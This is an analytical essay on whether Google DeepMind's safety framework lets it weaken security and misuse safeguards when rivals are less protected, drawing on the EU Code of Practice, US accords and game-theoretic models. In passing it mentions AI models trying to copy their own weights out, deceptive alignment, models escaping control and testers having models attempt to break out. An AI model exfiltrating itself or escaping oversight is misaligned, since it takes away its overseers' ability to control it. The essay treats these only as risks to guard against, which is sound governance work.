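The most detailed common standard is the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. In July 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that Google would sign the Code, and Meta refused to sign.

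The Code mostly sets a procedure for deciding how much risk a model may pose. Signatories define their own measurable tiers of risk, explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable, and add a margin for error. They may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict or withhold it until they have reduced those risks. Two companies could therefore follow every step and accept quite different levels of risk.

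The Code does, however, set something like a shared minimum for security. Signatories must aim to withstand insiders and an outside attacker equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major hacking infrastructure already in place. Insiders include AI models that try to copy their own weights out. The Code also lists measures, including encrypted storage, background checks, sandboxes around models and regular attempts by testers to break in. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

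Google introduced its "2+" level nine months after the Code came out, and described it as a defence against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", nearly the same attackers as in the Code. Google did not say that the Code was the reason, but the match suggests that a common rule led it to raise its recommendation, even though some competitors had not accepted that rule. If so, Google did not need industry-wide adoption before raising its recommendation.

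Signatories must also give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, their full framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model before sale. The report has to describe the security measures and how far they align with standards such as RAND's. Because all these reports go to one office, the regulator could compare protection across companies, which no competitor can do. The drafting chairs doubted that the office had the staff for this. They wanted its AI safety unit expanded to 100 people, and complained that nobody there had time to follow developments at the frontier.

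### Where the Code allows comparison with other models

The Code contains two provisions that let a signatory do less because of another model, and neither works like Google's comparison rules.

Under one of them, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the full assessment with acceptable results. The signatory must know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. It also must not introduce materially different scenarios for harm, or have any known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase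 the risk.

A new model that passes this comparison needs no independent outside evaluation for the risk in question, and the signatory can skip some public reporting. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large model and two smaller ones together. Once the company has shown that the large model is safe, it has little left to do for the smaller ones if it protects them similarly. This is the opposite of Google's comparison, because a company relies on the other model being safe, and a rival's carelessness counts against using its model as the reference.

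In principle the reference could be a competitor's model, but the signatory would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. This is unrealistic for a closed model and uncertain for an open one, since the weights alone don't show how the developer trained it. Under METR's example framework, the signatory would also need access to training details, which would exclude many open models. If the reference later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the full assessment. Google's framework includes no such deadline for an outdated comparison.

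The other provision exempts a model from the Code's security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Securing a weaker model does little good if thieves can download a stronger one. The exemption doesn't cover safeguards against misuse, and it doesn't apply when the stronger model is closed, even if that model is poorly secured.

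| Situation | Google's version 3.1 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| An equally capable closed model has weaker security | Google may match its level | No exemption |
| An equally capable open-weight model exists | Google may lower its recommended level | No exemption on a literal reading |
| A more capable open-weight model exists | No separate rule | Exempt from the security commitment |
| An equally capable public model has few safeguards against misuse | Counts towards accepting the risk | Not addressed directly |

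The word "inferior" is ambiguous when models have different strengths. If a Google model were worse than an open one at programming but better at virology, it would be hard to call the Google model inferior, and reading the exemption broadly would leave the dangerous skill unguarded. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of reducing systemic risks, which favours the stricter reading. But they don't specify which capabilities to compare, or how a company should treat a small difference in test scores.

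The last row of the table leaves a larger gap. Signatories must gather information about the wider world when they assess a risk, and the Code suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market. But the Code neither permits nor forbids signatories to conclude that a weakly protected rival makes their own model's risk acceptable. Google could argue that the risks "stemming from the model" include only those the model adds. A regulator could answer that a model which helps someone build a weapon has created a risk, whether or not another model would have helped too.

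Google would at least have to share such an argument with the AI Office. Its report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and, like OpenAI's legal document, name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The public would see only a summary, from which Google may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Washington's private standard and public accord

The US federal government may now be able to judge whether companies' protections are similar. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government testing, while OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their 2024 agreements. Officials wanted to understand the models' security implications before release. By testing models from all five companies, the government can notice when one is much easier to misuse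 than the rest.

In August, Fortune's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. Participation would be voluntary, and only a select group of companies would know the details. Google attended a White House meeting on the subject that week, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). A confidential standard might make the participants' safeguards more alike, and keeping it confidential could prevent attackers from learning how testers look for weaknesses. But a developer outside the group can't match a standard it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether anyone has met it.

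On 29 September 2026, Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories include Meta, which had refused to sign the EU Code, but no Chinese developer. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An external auditor could make a real difference to a company like Google, which has decided internally how much risk is acceptable. But an auditor could find that two companies each followed their own controls even if one company's controls were weaker.

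Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators inside several companies could supply some of the knowledge that Google's condition requires. An agreement on pace would do most to help meet the condition if it included the developers that publish weights. If only closed developers slowed down, open models would catch up sooner, and safeguards on the closed models would gain less time.

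### Google's appeal to the industry

Google has joined several of these efforts and has usefully stated its recommended security as a minimum for the whole field. The recommendation uses RAND's scale, so other companies can say whether they aim higher or lower. This fits Google DeepMind's February 2025 call for common standards.

Google's commitments to share information are weaker than that appeal suggests. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google "may also consider" disclosing information to outside organisations to promote shared learning and coordinated risk mitigation. It aims to inform governments only once a model already poses a serious danger, which is late for building a common standard. A company that believes its safeguards depend on everyone else's has a strong reason to show others what it does, at least in outline. Google could publish the security level it has reached for each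 model, or have an outside auditor confirm it, without showing thieves how its defences work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found that one of the frameworks it compared required independent security audits. Google's framework mentions auditing only as an example of a possible safeguard.

Google asks the field to adopt a minimum, but its own comparison rules allow it to go below that minimum when comparable models are less secure.

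The gap is widest for models that could fully automate AI research. Google wants the whole field to protect these models against state hackers, at SL4, but neither Senate Bill 53 nor the EU Code requires that level. The outside attacker defined in the Code is not a state. Signatories must also plan for "other expected threat actors", but each company decides which ones to expect. Google would do more to bring its condition about by proposing how developers could reach SL4 together, with a date and a way to verify it, than by repeating that the field must act.

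## Does a safeguard lose its value when others lack it?

Some developers will probably keep publishing their models' weights, so it is unlikely that every relevant company will match Google's protection soon. Whether that gives Google a reason to wait depends on how much good a safeguard does in the meantime. The argument for waiting is much stronger for safeguards against theft than for safeguards against accidents inside Google's own systems, because a thief who meets strong defences at one company can try another, while preventing an accident at Google doesn't shift it elsewhere.

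### How separate efforts combine

Google calls the safety of frontier AI a global public good. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of such a good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much of the good as the smallest contributor provides, while under a best-shot rule everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides.

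The economist Hal Varian applied these rules to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding* and illustrated them with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total effort of everyone building its wall. If the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, it depends on the weakest stretch. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best builder.

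If a wall's strength depends on the builders' total effort, a builder who works while the others rest still strengthens it. If its strength depends on its lowest point, he adds nothing by raising his own stretch above his neighbours'. Google's "only if" claim describes something close to the second case, and its milder "significantly reduced" describes something between the two.

### Five developers with the same model

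Suppose five developers hold equivalent models. Each year thieves have a 10 per cent chance of stealing any one developer's weights, or 1 per cent if that developer has hardened its security. The thefts are independent, so a failure at one company makes success at another no more likely. Because the models are equivalent, the first theft does all the harm and a second adds nothing. What matters is therefore the chance of at least one theft. If *k* developers have hardened, it is

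1 − 0.9^(5 − *k*) × 0.99^*k*.

| Developers that have hardened | Yearly chance of at least one theft | Reduction from the latest to harden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | – |
| 1 | 35.0% | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 28.6% | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 21.4% | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 13.5% | 7.9 points |
| 5 | 4.9% | 8.6 points |

If society called its protection effective only when the chance fell below 5 per cent, Google's claim would be exactly true of the example, since even four hardened developers leave the chance at 13.5 per cent. Yet the first developer to harden cuts the risk by 5.9 points alone, more than two-thirds of the reduction the last one achieves. A safeguard can therefore be well worth having when only one developer adopts it, even if it is fully effective only when all do. Concluding from Google's claim that a safeguard is worthless unless all adopt it requires a further assumption about thieves.

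The example partly supports Google. Each developer that hardens its security makes the next one's effort more valuable, because preventing a theft at one company helps only if thieves don't get an equivalent model from another. Google therefore has good reason to press its competitors to improve their security, as Google DeepMind did in February 2025. "Significantly reduced" is also fair, since a lone adopter's effort achieves about a third less than it would if the other four developers had already hardened.

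Thefts may not be independent. In a pure weakest-link case, a single gang makes one attempt a year and always picks the weakest target. It succeeds 10 per cent of the time as long as any developer remains unhardened, so hardening the first four developers doesn't lower the chance of a theft, and hardening the fifth cuts it from 10 per cent to 1. If one of the five publishes its weights, hardening the other four achieves nothing, even if they all do it together.

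Real thieves probably fall somewhere between these cases. Developers keep their defences secret, so an outsider can't easily tell which company is the weakest. A stolen password or a disgruntled employee gives access to only one company, but a state hacking agency may have the time to study all five and choose. If half of the thefts that a developer prevents happen at another company instead, the first hardening is worth about 3 points rather than 5.9. The share of thieves who would move on matters most for security, and Google doesn't estimate it in its framework.

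The value of a safeguard also depends on how many developers have an equivalent model. If only one does, it can cut the chance of theft from 10 per cent to 1 per cent by itself, and thieves have no weaker target to turn to. The leading developer therefore gains the most from acting alone, while its lead lasts.

### Harm that a model does by itself

Suppose instead that each of the five models has a 10 per cent yearly chance of causing a severe accident by pursuing an aim its developer never intended, and that close monitoring cuts this to 1 per cent. Unlike thefts of equivalent models, accidents each do separate damage, so the expected number of accidents is a better measure than the chance of at least one. With no monitoring anywhere, the expected number is 0.5 a year. The first developer to monitor its model reduces this to 0.41, and the last reduces it from 0.14 to 0.05. Each developer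 that adds monitoring prevents 0.09 expected accidents a year, whatever the others do.

Some accidents, however, might be final. If one AI system permanently took control away from humanity, a second would make no difference, and the gain would again be as shown in the table, 5.9 points for a developer that acts alone and 8.6 for the last one to adopt the safeguard. But the gain can't fall to zero, as it does with the choosy gang, because nobody here is looking for an easier target.

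Google states in version 2.0 that deceptive alignment calls for safeguards on every such system. That statement therefore gives no developer a reason to leave its own system unmonitored.

### When a developer would act alone

A safeguard can benefit society and still cost a company more than the company gains from it. Let *V* be what each of the five developers would pay to avoid an otherwise certain theft of the shared capability from any one of them, and let *c* be the yearly cost of hardening. As before, thefts are independent. Before subtracting *c*, a developer gains 0.059*V* if it hardens alone and 0.086*V* if it hardens after all the others. If all five harden, each gains 0.36*V*.

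| Cost of hardening | What each developer prefers | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.059*V* | To harden, whatever the others do | No dilemma |
| 0.059*V* to 0.086*V* | To harden if enough others do | Assurance game |
| 0.086*V* to 0.36*V* | Not to harden, though all would gain if all did | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 0.36*V* | Not to harden, even together | No joint gain for the developers |

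If *V* is $1 billion and hardening costs $40 million a year, each developer hardens in its own interest, and a condition about competitors serves no purpose. If hardening costs $70 million a year, a developer that acts alone gets a benefit of only $59 million, but it gets $86 million if the others have all hardened. The group then has two stable states, one in which all five developers harden and one in which none do.

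Which state the developers reach depends on trust. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, proposed that a company should cooperate when it expects a higher return from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks others are to cooperate. If the other four developers are treated as a bloc that either hardens or doesn't, then at $70 million a developer should harden if it sees at least a 40 per cent chance that the others will. At $80 million it needs 76 per cent. A promise to harden if the others do can give them that confidence, and the company that makes it has no reason to break it, because it prefers to harden once the others have.

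Such a promise does not have to wait for everyone. The third developer to harden gains $71 million, slightly more than the $70 million cost, so once two have hardened, the third has a selfish reason to follow, and then so do the fourth and fifth. Two companies that trusted each other could start the process, whereas Google's texts refer to "all relevant organizations".

If hardening instead costs $200 million, each company pays that amount and gains $360 million when all five harden. But any one of them could save $200 million by quietly dropping out, and would lose only $86 million from the higher risk. A company that promises to harden if the others do would therefore want to break its promise once they had acted. The others know this, so the promise gives them little reason to act. The companies need a way to punish any that defect.

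Askell and colleagues note that when companies deal with each other repeatedly, one that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year. The payoffs may then resemble those of an assurance game. But the other companies can retaliate only if they notice the cheating, and AI companies can see very little of one another's security.

Outside enforcement is more promising. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of self-regulation, Responsible Care in the chemicals industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator stands behind it and can impose real sanctions. Varian found that the form of the law also matters. When the outcome depends on whichever company makes the least effort, making companies pay for any failure does not generally produce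 the right level of effort, but a rule that makes them pay only if they fall below a set standard of care can. The minimum level of security in the EU's Code of Practice resembles such a standard, although companies can decline to sign the Code.

These figures all describe the developer's own interest, but Google's claim is about *social* value. Suppose a theft would cost each of the five developers $1 billion and the rest of the world $20 billion. The first developer to harden then spends $200 million to produce a benefit of 0.059 × $25 billion, or about $1.5 billion. The company loses money by acting alone, but the total benefit is several times what it spends. The prisoner's dilemma therefore explains why a company might lack the incentive to harden alone, but it doesn't support the idea that hardening alone would be useless.

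Those incentives may also be better than the example suggests. A developer that secures its weights protects a product it has spent heavily to build, and it gets that benefit regardless of anyone else's security. If hardening saves it $150 million a year in expected commercial losses, the $200 million programme has a net cost of $50 million, and the developer no longer faces a dilemma.

### Arguments for a condition

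The most attractive defence of conditional safeguards is that they reward cooperation. If Google strengthens its security regardless of what others do, a competitor can benefit from the lower risk without contributing. Making Google's effort depend on the competitor's gives the competitor more to gain by contributing. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a large gain if all do, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage for one that exploits the others, and a large loss if nobody cooperates. A credible conditional promise increases confidence that others will cooperate and reduces the advantage of exploiting them.

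But a competitor has to be able to rely on the promise. Google's adoption condition didn't commit the company to adopt its protocols if others did, so it gave competitors little reason for confidence. Askell and colleagues also observe that trust and distrust reinforce themselves, because a company that visibly trusts or distrusts another gives it grounds to respond in kind. A competitor that read only that Google's adoption "may depend" on others could reasonably have concluded that Google was unsure about going ahead.

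Google now allows itself to match others' security, which is a different kind of condition. In Varian's weakest-link model, a self-interested party matches the other's effort, up to the level it would choose if the other party were no constraint. When both parties do this, any common level between zero and the lower of their two limits is stable. A matching rule will therefore hold security in place whether it is good or bad, and nothing in the rule would move an industry from one to the other.

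The second defence is that a careful developer may lose to less careful rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

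This example assumes that *μ* is 1, that every team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, and that nobody knows how capable any team is. Each team's best choice in the model is then a safety level of 1 divided by the number of teams. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, which each choose 0.5, and rises to 80 per cent with five, which each choose 0.2. If one of the five chooses complete safety while the other four stay at 0.2, its chance of winning falls from 20 per cent to less than 1 in 10,000, but the chance of disaster stays at almost 80 per cent.

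This argument is more troubling than the one about thieves because it also covers accidents. A careful developer removes its own share of the danger, but the total may not fall if a careless developer takes the lead instead.

However, the result depends on the settings. With *μ* at 5, so that ability counts for much more than corner-cutting, all five teams choose complete safety. Halving the hostility between them at the original setting doubles their safety from 0.2 to 0.4. The model also has a single winner, whose AI is the only one that matters, whereas several companies now sell powerful AI systems at the same time and overtake one another every few months. Askell and colleagues caution that being first may not bring a great advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. A safeguard that delays a company by a few weeks also does not put it in the position of the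 team with no chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 67 per cent if each knows how capable both are. A company using a comparison rule has to know how capable its rivals' models are, which is the kind of knowledge that raises the risk in this model. The finding doesn't cover knowledge of safeguards, so it is compatible with Askell and colleagues' advice that companies be open about their precautions.

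Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind safety frameworks, made the practical case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If-then commitments are the promises in these frameworks to have certain protections in place if a model becomes dangerous enough. Karnofsky worried that responsible companies would keep such promises while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. He suggested that early, voluntary commitments could include "escape clauses", which would let a company stop following its commitments if a developer that ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models.

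His trigger is much narrower than Google's comparison rules because it requires a rival to be about to overtake the company, while Google's rules require only a comparable model with weaker protection. In 2024, he also expected developers interested in such commitments to build most of the next generation's best models, so he hoped the clause would not be needed soon.

Karnofsky's reasoning also makes this defence hard to extend to security. He points out that if careful developers guard their weights poorly, someone willing to steal a model and run it with few precautions may gain the advantage. A company that saves money on security to keep its lead over careless rivals may therefore lose that lead to them. Concern for competitiveness is a reason to avoid long pauses and crippling restrictions on products, but a much weaker reason to leave the weights exposed, unless the security measures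 slow research so much that the company would lose its lead anyway.

The last defence is candour about the limits of acting alone. A company that claimed to protect the public by securing its own models would mislead people, while admitting those limits gives governments a reason to step in. Karnofsky shows this candour when he writes that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that developers should ultimately face stricter rules than they would set for themselves.

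This is a good defence of the effectiveness claim, which is true and important. But it doesn't defend the adoption condition or the comparison rules, because Google could admit that its safeguards are not enough and still apply them.

### Going first

People who want developers to act alone often say that others will follow a good example. Whether others do depends on how the parties' efforts combine. In Varian's weakest-link case, letting one party move first while the other watches removes the bad outcomes, because the first mover knows the second will match it and so goes straight to the highest level both will accept. Google's strongest claim about its safeguards is that they work only if everyone has them. Leading by example should work best under that same condition, so if Google believes the claim, it has a reason to harden its security visibly and early.

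The leader can secure only the level that both are willing to accept, which depends on whoever cares least about the outcome. If that is a developer determined to publish its weights, the level is zero, and the leader's example achieves nothing for equivalent models. Where security depends on the parties' combined effort, the second party can do less when it sees the first working hard. Varian found that in this case moving in turn never produces more security than moving at the same time, and sometimes produces less.

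The experimental evidence favours the more hopeful case. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute in turn under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that people would exploit one another's contributions least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows theoretically that arrangements that need no outside enforcer can leave the parties better off when they provide "weaker-link" goods. For these goods, small contributions matter most but larger ones still count, as in the example of the five developers. Neither work is about AI companies, which have far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment and see much less of what the others contribute.

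In one case, Google may have followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations, and Google later took what the Slovenian news report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* described as a similar step with Gemini 4 Argon. But the two companies might have acted independently, since both had reason to fear that criminals would use such models against banks and hospitals, and both were dealing with the same government.

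A better argument for going first is that somebody has to find out what works. Karnofsky expects early adopters to learn which tests and protections are practical, so that industry standards and then regulation can build on them. This knowledge is close to a best-shot good, because once one company has shown how to protect a model without ruining its research, others can copy the method. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI described how it now trains its frontier models without live access to the internet and has its strongest models try to break out. It acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases. Competitors can now see that a leading company considers such measures feasible, and roughly how it carries them out.

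The temptation to wait for someone else is also greatest with best-shot goods. According to Varian's summary of Hirshleifer's results, the efficient solution is generally for the lowest-cost provider to supply such a good alone. Google is a plausible candidate to provide expensive security, since it already runs a large security operation and says that its protection often exceeds its own recommendations. If every developer waits for the whole field before attempting SL4, nobody will learn how to reach it, and the field will have no tested standard to adopt.

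Adopting a safeguard first can also discourage others from following. If Google adopted SL4 alone and visibly fell behind, its competitors would conclude that strong security puts a company at a disadvantage. This is a reason for Google to start early and add the measures gradually, while its models are still below the level that requires them.

### Which of Google's safeguards the argument covers

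| Safeguard | What Google gains by applying it alone | Is a lack of it elsewhere a reason to hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against misuse by customers | Little if an equally capable public model is easier to misuse; otherwise most of the benefit | Sometimes, one capability at a time |
| "2+" security against criminals and insiders | Something, though some thieves will turn to other companies | In part |
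| SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research | Little if comparable models are easy to steal; a great deal if Google alone has one | Only once others have such models |
| Security against a model copying itself out | Google's own share of the danger | No |
| Monitoring and control of Google's own models | Google's own share of the danger | No |
| Early-warning tests and safety cases | Better decisions about its own models | No |

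Google DeepMind made the collective-action argument about security, but it fits safeguards against misuse better. A criminal whom Gemini refuses can open an account with another company in minutes, whereas a thief who fails to break into Google has to start a new operation elsewhere. The extra measures in "2+" are partly aimed at insiders. The argument applies less to insiders than to a gang that can choose which company to steal from, because a Google employee who wants to sell a model can take only those he can access. It still has some force, since his buyer might bribe someone at another company instead.

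The security that protects a model from theft also keeps the model from copying itself out of Google's systems, so weaker security at other developers is not enough to justify Google lowering its own. Google would need to show separately that its protection against the model itself remained adequate, which its framework does not require.

Google insists most firmly on field-wide action for SL4, and there the strength of its argument depends on timing. If a state agency can steal an equivalent model from a careless competitor, SL4 may burden Google heavily and protect very little. But the first company to build a model that can fully automate AI research will, for a time, be the only one with such a model to steal. If that company is Google, its security will do the most good before any competitor has reached the level at which Google says the field should adopt SL4.

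## Is it an escape hatch?

An escape hatch lets a company drop a commitment that has become burdensome without openly breaking it. The charge against Google is that its wording about other developers lets it use weaker safeguards whenever strong ones become too burdensome, and still truthfully say it kept to its framework. The charge is about what the text permits, so it could be true even if Google has never used the permission, and nobody has shown that Google used it for Gemini 4 Argon. Even if Google wrote the passages to save money, the charge could be false, because the exception could still have firm limits.

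Most serious rules need exceptions, so conditional wording settles little. Five questions help to separate a bounded exception from an escape hatch:

1. Does the company define the trigger well enough for an outsider to tell whether it has occurred?
2. Does it name who decides?
3. Must it have evidence that the trigger has occurred?
4. Must it announce that it is using the exception?
5. Does it set a level below which its safeguards may not fall?

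Whether a company announces that it is relying on the trigger matters most, because an escape hatch works by letting the company avoid openly breaking its commitment. Critics can dispute the company's reading of a vague trigger if it announces that it is relying on one, but they can't check even a precise trigger that it applies in secret.

### Google's texts under the five questions

| | Adoption condition (version 2.0) | Comparison rule for deployment safeguards (version 3.1) | Comparison rule for security (version 3.1) |
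|---|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | No | Partly: similarly capable public models with few safeguards | Partly: models with similar capabilities "or risk profiles" |
| Named decision-maker | No | An "appropriate governance function", not named | Google, with no body specified |
| Evidence | None | A safety case at a CCL, with no standard of proof about rivals | None specified |
| Announcement | None | None | None |
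| Minimum level | None | None that is independent of rivals | The level of the comparable models |

The adoption condition fails on every count. "Escape hatch" is a fair description of it, even if one objects that Google had barely made a commitment to escape from when it wrote that its adoption "may depend" on others. Read literally, the condition also withdrew Google's firmer promises about deployment safeguards.

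The comparison rule for deployment safeguards does better, mainly because Google must put its argument in a safety case. The rule may also give Google less extra freedom than it seems to. Google leaves "acceptable" undefined, so a reviewer who wanted to approve a weakly protected model could probably do so without mentioning competitors, though the rule would give them a respectable reason for approving it.

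The security rule matters more because it modifies a definite standard, and it comes closest to an escape hatch of the passages now in force. It can allow a model with SL2 security to pass where Google recommends "2+", and Google doesn't have to provide evidence or make an announcement.

Google has become less specific about who decides. In version 2.0, it named three internal councils that might approve response plans. In version 3.1, it writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but names no council or officer. The newsletter review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* complained that readers can't learn who may block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google promises to assess at least once a year whether it has followed the framework, and its corporate governance bodies review the result.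 Such a review could catch an abuse of the comparison rules, but Google does not promise to publish the review.

### Three judgements, each easy to get wrong

Even a well-bounded exception would do harm if companies could not make the comparison reliably. Williams and colleagues examined that problem in an October 2025 GovAI brief, which did not go through formal peer review. Their argument is based on how the policies would work, so it can show how the practice might fail, but they have no data on how often companies misjudge one another.

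The brief counts thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, one more than METR counted that December. At least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon is the least clear case because it mentions only "publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

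According to the brief, only Anthropic and OpenAI gave a detailed justification. Google gave only a bracketed remark in version 3.0 about the limited marginal benefit of higher security. The brief understates how far Google had gone, because it quotes that passage and the preamble but not the criteria by which Google had also begun to count rivals' models in favour of releasing its own.

Williams and colleagues find the practice unusual compared with other industries. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does require a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. But that holds newcomers to a good standard, whereas a developer using Google's security rule could choose a poor one. The closest parallel in the brief is biosecurity, where one more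 laboratory working on a virus that many already hold may add little risk, though those laboratories are strictly regulated.

A company that wants to lower its safeguards because of a rival first has to judge the rival's capability, and the danger is that it will overestimate it. Companies find it hard to judge even whether their own models have crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and model cards, which can be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that don't match its own. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, but none of the frameworks requires it.

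Next, the company has to judge the rival's safeguards, which it could underestimate because many are secret and because different techniques can achieve the same protection. One developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data while another trains its model to refuse dangerous requests. A company that looked only for its own technique would conclude that the rival had nothing comparable.

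Finally, the company must conclude that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. It needs to decide what "meaningfully" means, which safeguards it can relax, and by how much. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how companies would carry out any of these steps.

If each of the three conclusions has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The errors that matter all lead to weaker safeguards, and the brief notes that companies may be biased in favour of their own protections and against their competitors', particularly under commercial pressure. Choosing among rivals adds to the problem, because a company that surveys five competitors and picks the one that looks worst protected is more likely than usual to have misjudged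 it.

### When the total rises anyway

Even if the company has judged the rival correctly, matching the rival's weaker safeguards could still increase the total risk from misuse. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for that risk to stay the same: criminals must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

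A small change to the earlier example of model N and its rival R shows why. In that example, 18 of the 20 groups that could misuse N could already misuse R, so releasing N added only two groups, within the reviewers' limit of five. But suppose four of the 18 don't know that R can help them, and another two lack the equipment to run R, which is only available as downloadable weights. Releasing N then gives the capability to eight new groups, so the reviewers should have refused it.

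If R plans attacks well but writes unreliable code, and N does the reverse, a group with both models could carry out an attack that it couldn't with either alone. Google's test is only whether other models are "similarly capable", and two models can have similar overall scores but different strengths.

Some risks also grow with the number of people who use a weakly protected model. The brief's examples are chatbots that worsen mental illness, assist suicide attempts or give harmful medical advice. These mostly fall outside Google's framework, which concerns larger disasters. But one of its CCLs covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour through their interactions, and the comparison rule for deployment safeguards applies to it. If a weakly protected chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a rival with 20 million users harms 200 people. A Google product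 with the same weakness and 500 million users would harm another 5,000. A manipulator who wants to reach Google's users also can't do so through the rival's product. Google's reviewers may consider the scope of a deployment, so they could take this into account, but the example in Google's criteria would steer them away from doing so.

Williams and colleagues think total risk is even less likely to stay the same for loss of control. Each poorly controlled model adds its own chance of escape, and several escaped models might exchange code or amplify one another's behaviour. Google's deployment criteria reflect this difference, but its security rule does not.

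### A sudden fall and a slow one

Safety standards could erode even if every company judged its rivals perfectly. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. The first is a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the baseline for everyone. One company releases a capable model with few safeguards, and several others relax theirs at about the same time to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The decline would be abrupt, so regulators and journalists might notice it.

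The slow version is harder to see. Each company accepts a small increase over the existing level of risk, and the next company measures its own increase from that slightly higher level. The brief calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) had already warned of it under the name "risk creep". Google helped found the Forum, which published the warning three months before Google added its comparison rules in version 3.0.

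In an invented example, the yearly chance of a severe attack starts at 1 in 1,000, and five companies each release three models a year. Each company allows itself to raise the risk by up to 5 per cent with every release, and each uses the full allowance. The resulting risk depends on what the 5 per cent refers to.

| Time | Models released | Yearly chance if each adds 5% of the latest level | Yearly chance if each adds 5% of the starting level |
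|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.0 in 1,000 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| After 1 year | 15 | 2.1 in 1,000 | 1.75 in 1,000 |
| After 2 years | 30 | 4.3 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 |
| After 3 years | 45 | 9.0 in 1,000 | 3.25 in 1,000 |

With the moving baseline, the danger has grown ninefold in three years, and every company can show that it never accepted more than a 5 per cent increase. The fixed baseline slows the growth considerably, but each model still gets its own allowance, so somebody would have to limit the total to stop the growth.

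The essay *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, points out that a company can also divide one large step into several small ones. A model that raised the risk by 10 per cent would fail a test with a 5 per cent limit, but two successive versions that each raised it by 4.9 per cent would pass. Google partly guards against this in its own models. It decides whether a new version needs a full test by comparing it with the last version it fully tested, so small gains in capability add up until they trigger another test. It has no similar defence against small changes in the baseline that rivals set.

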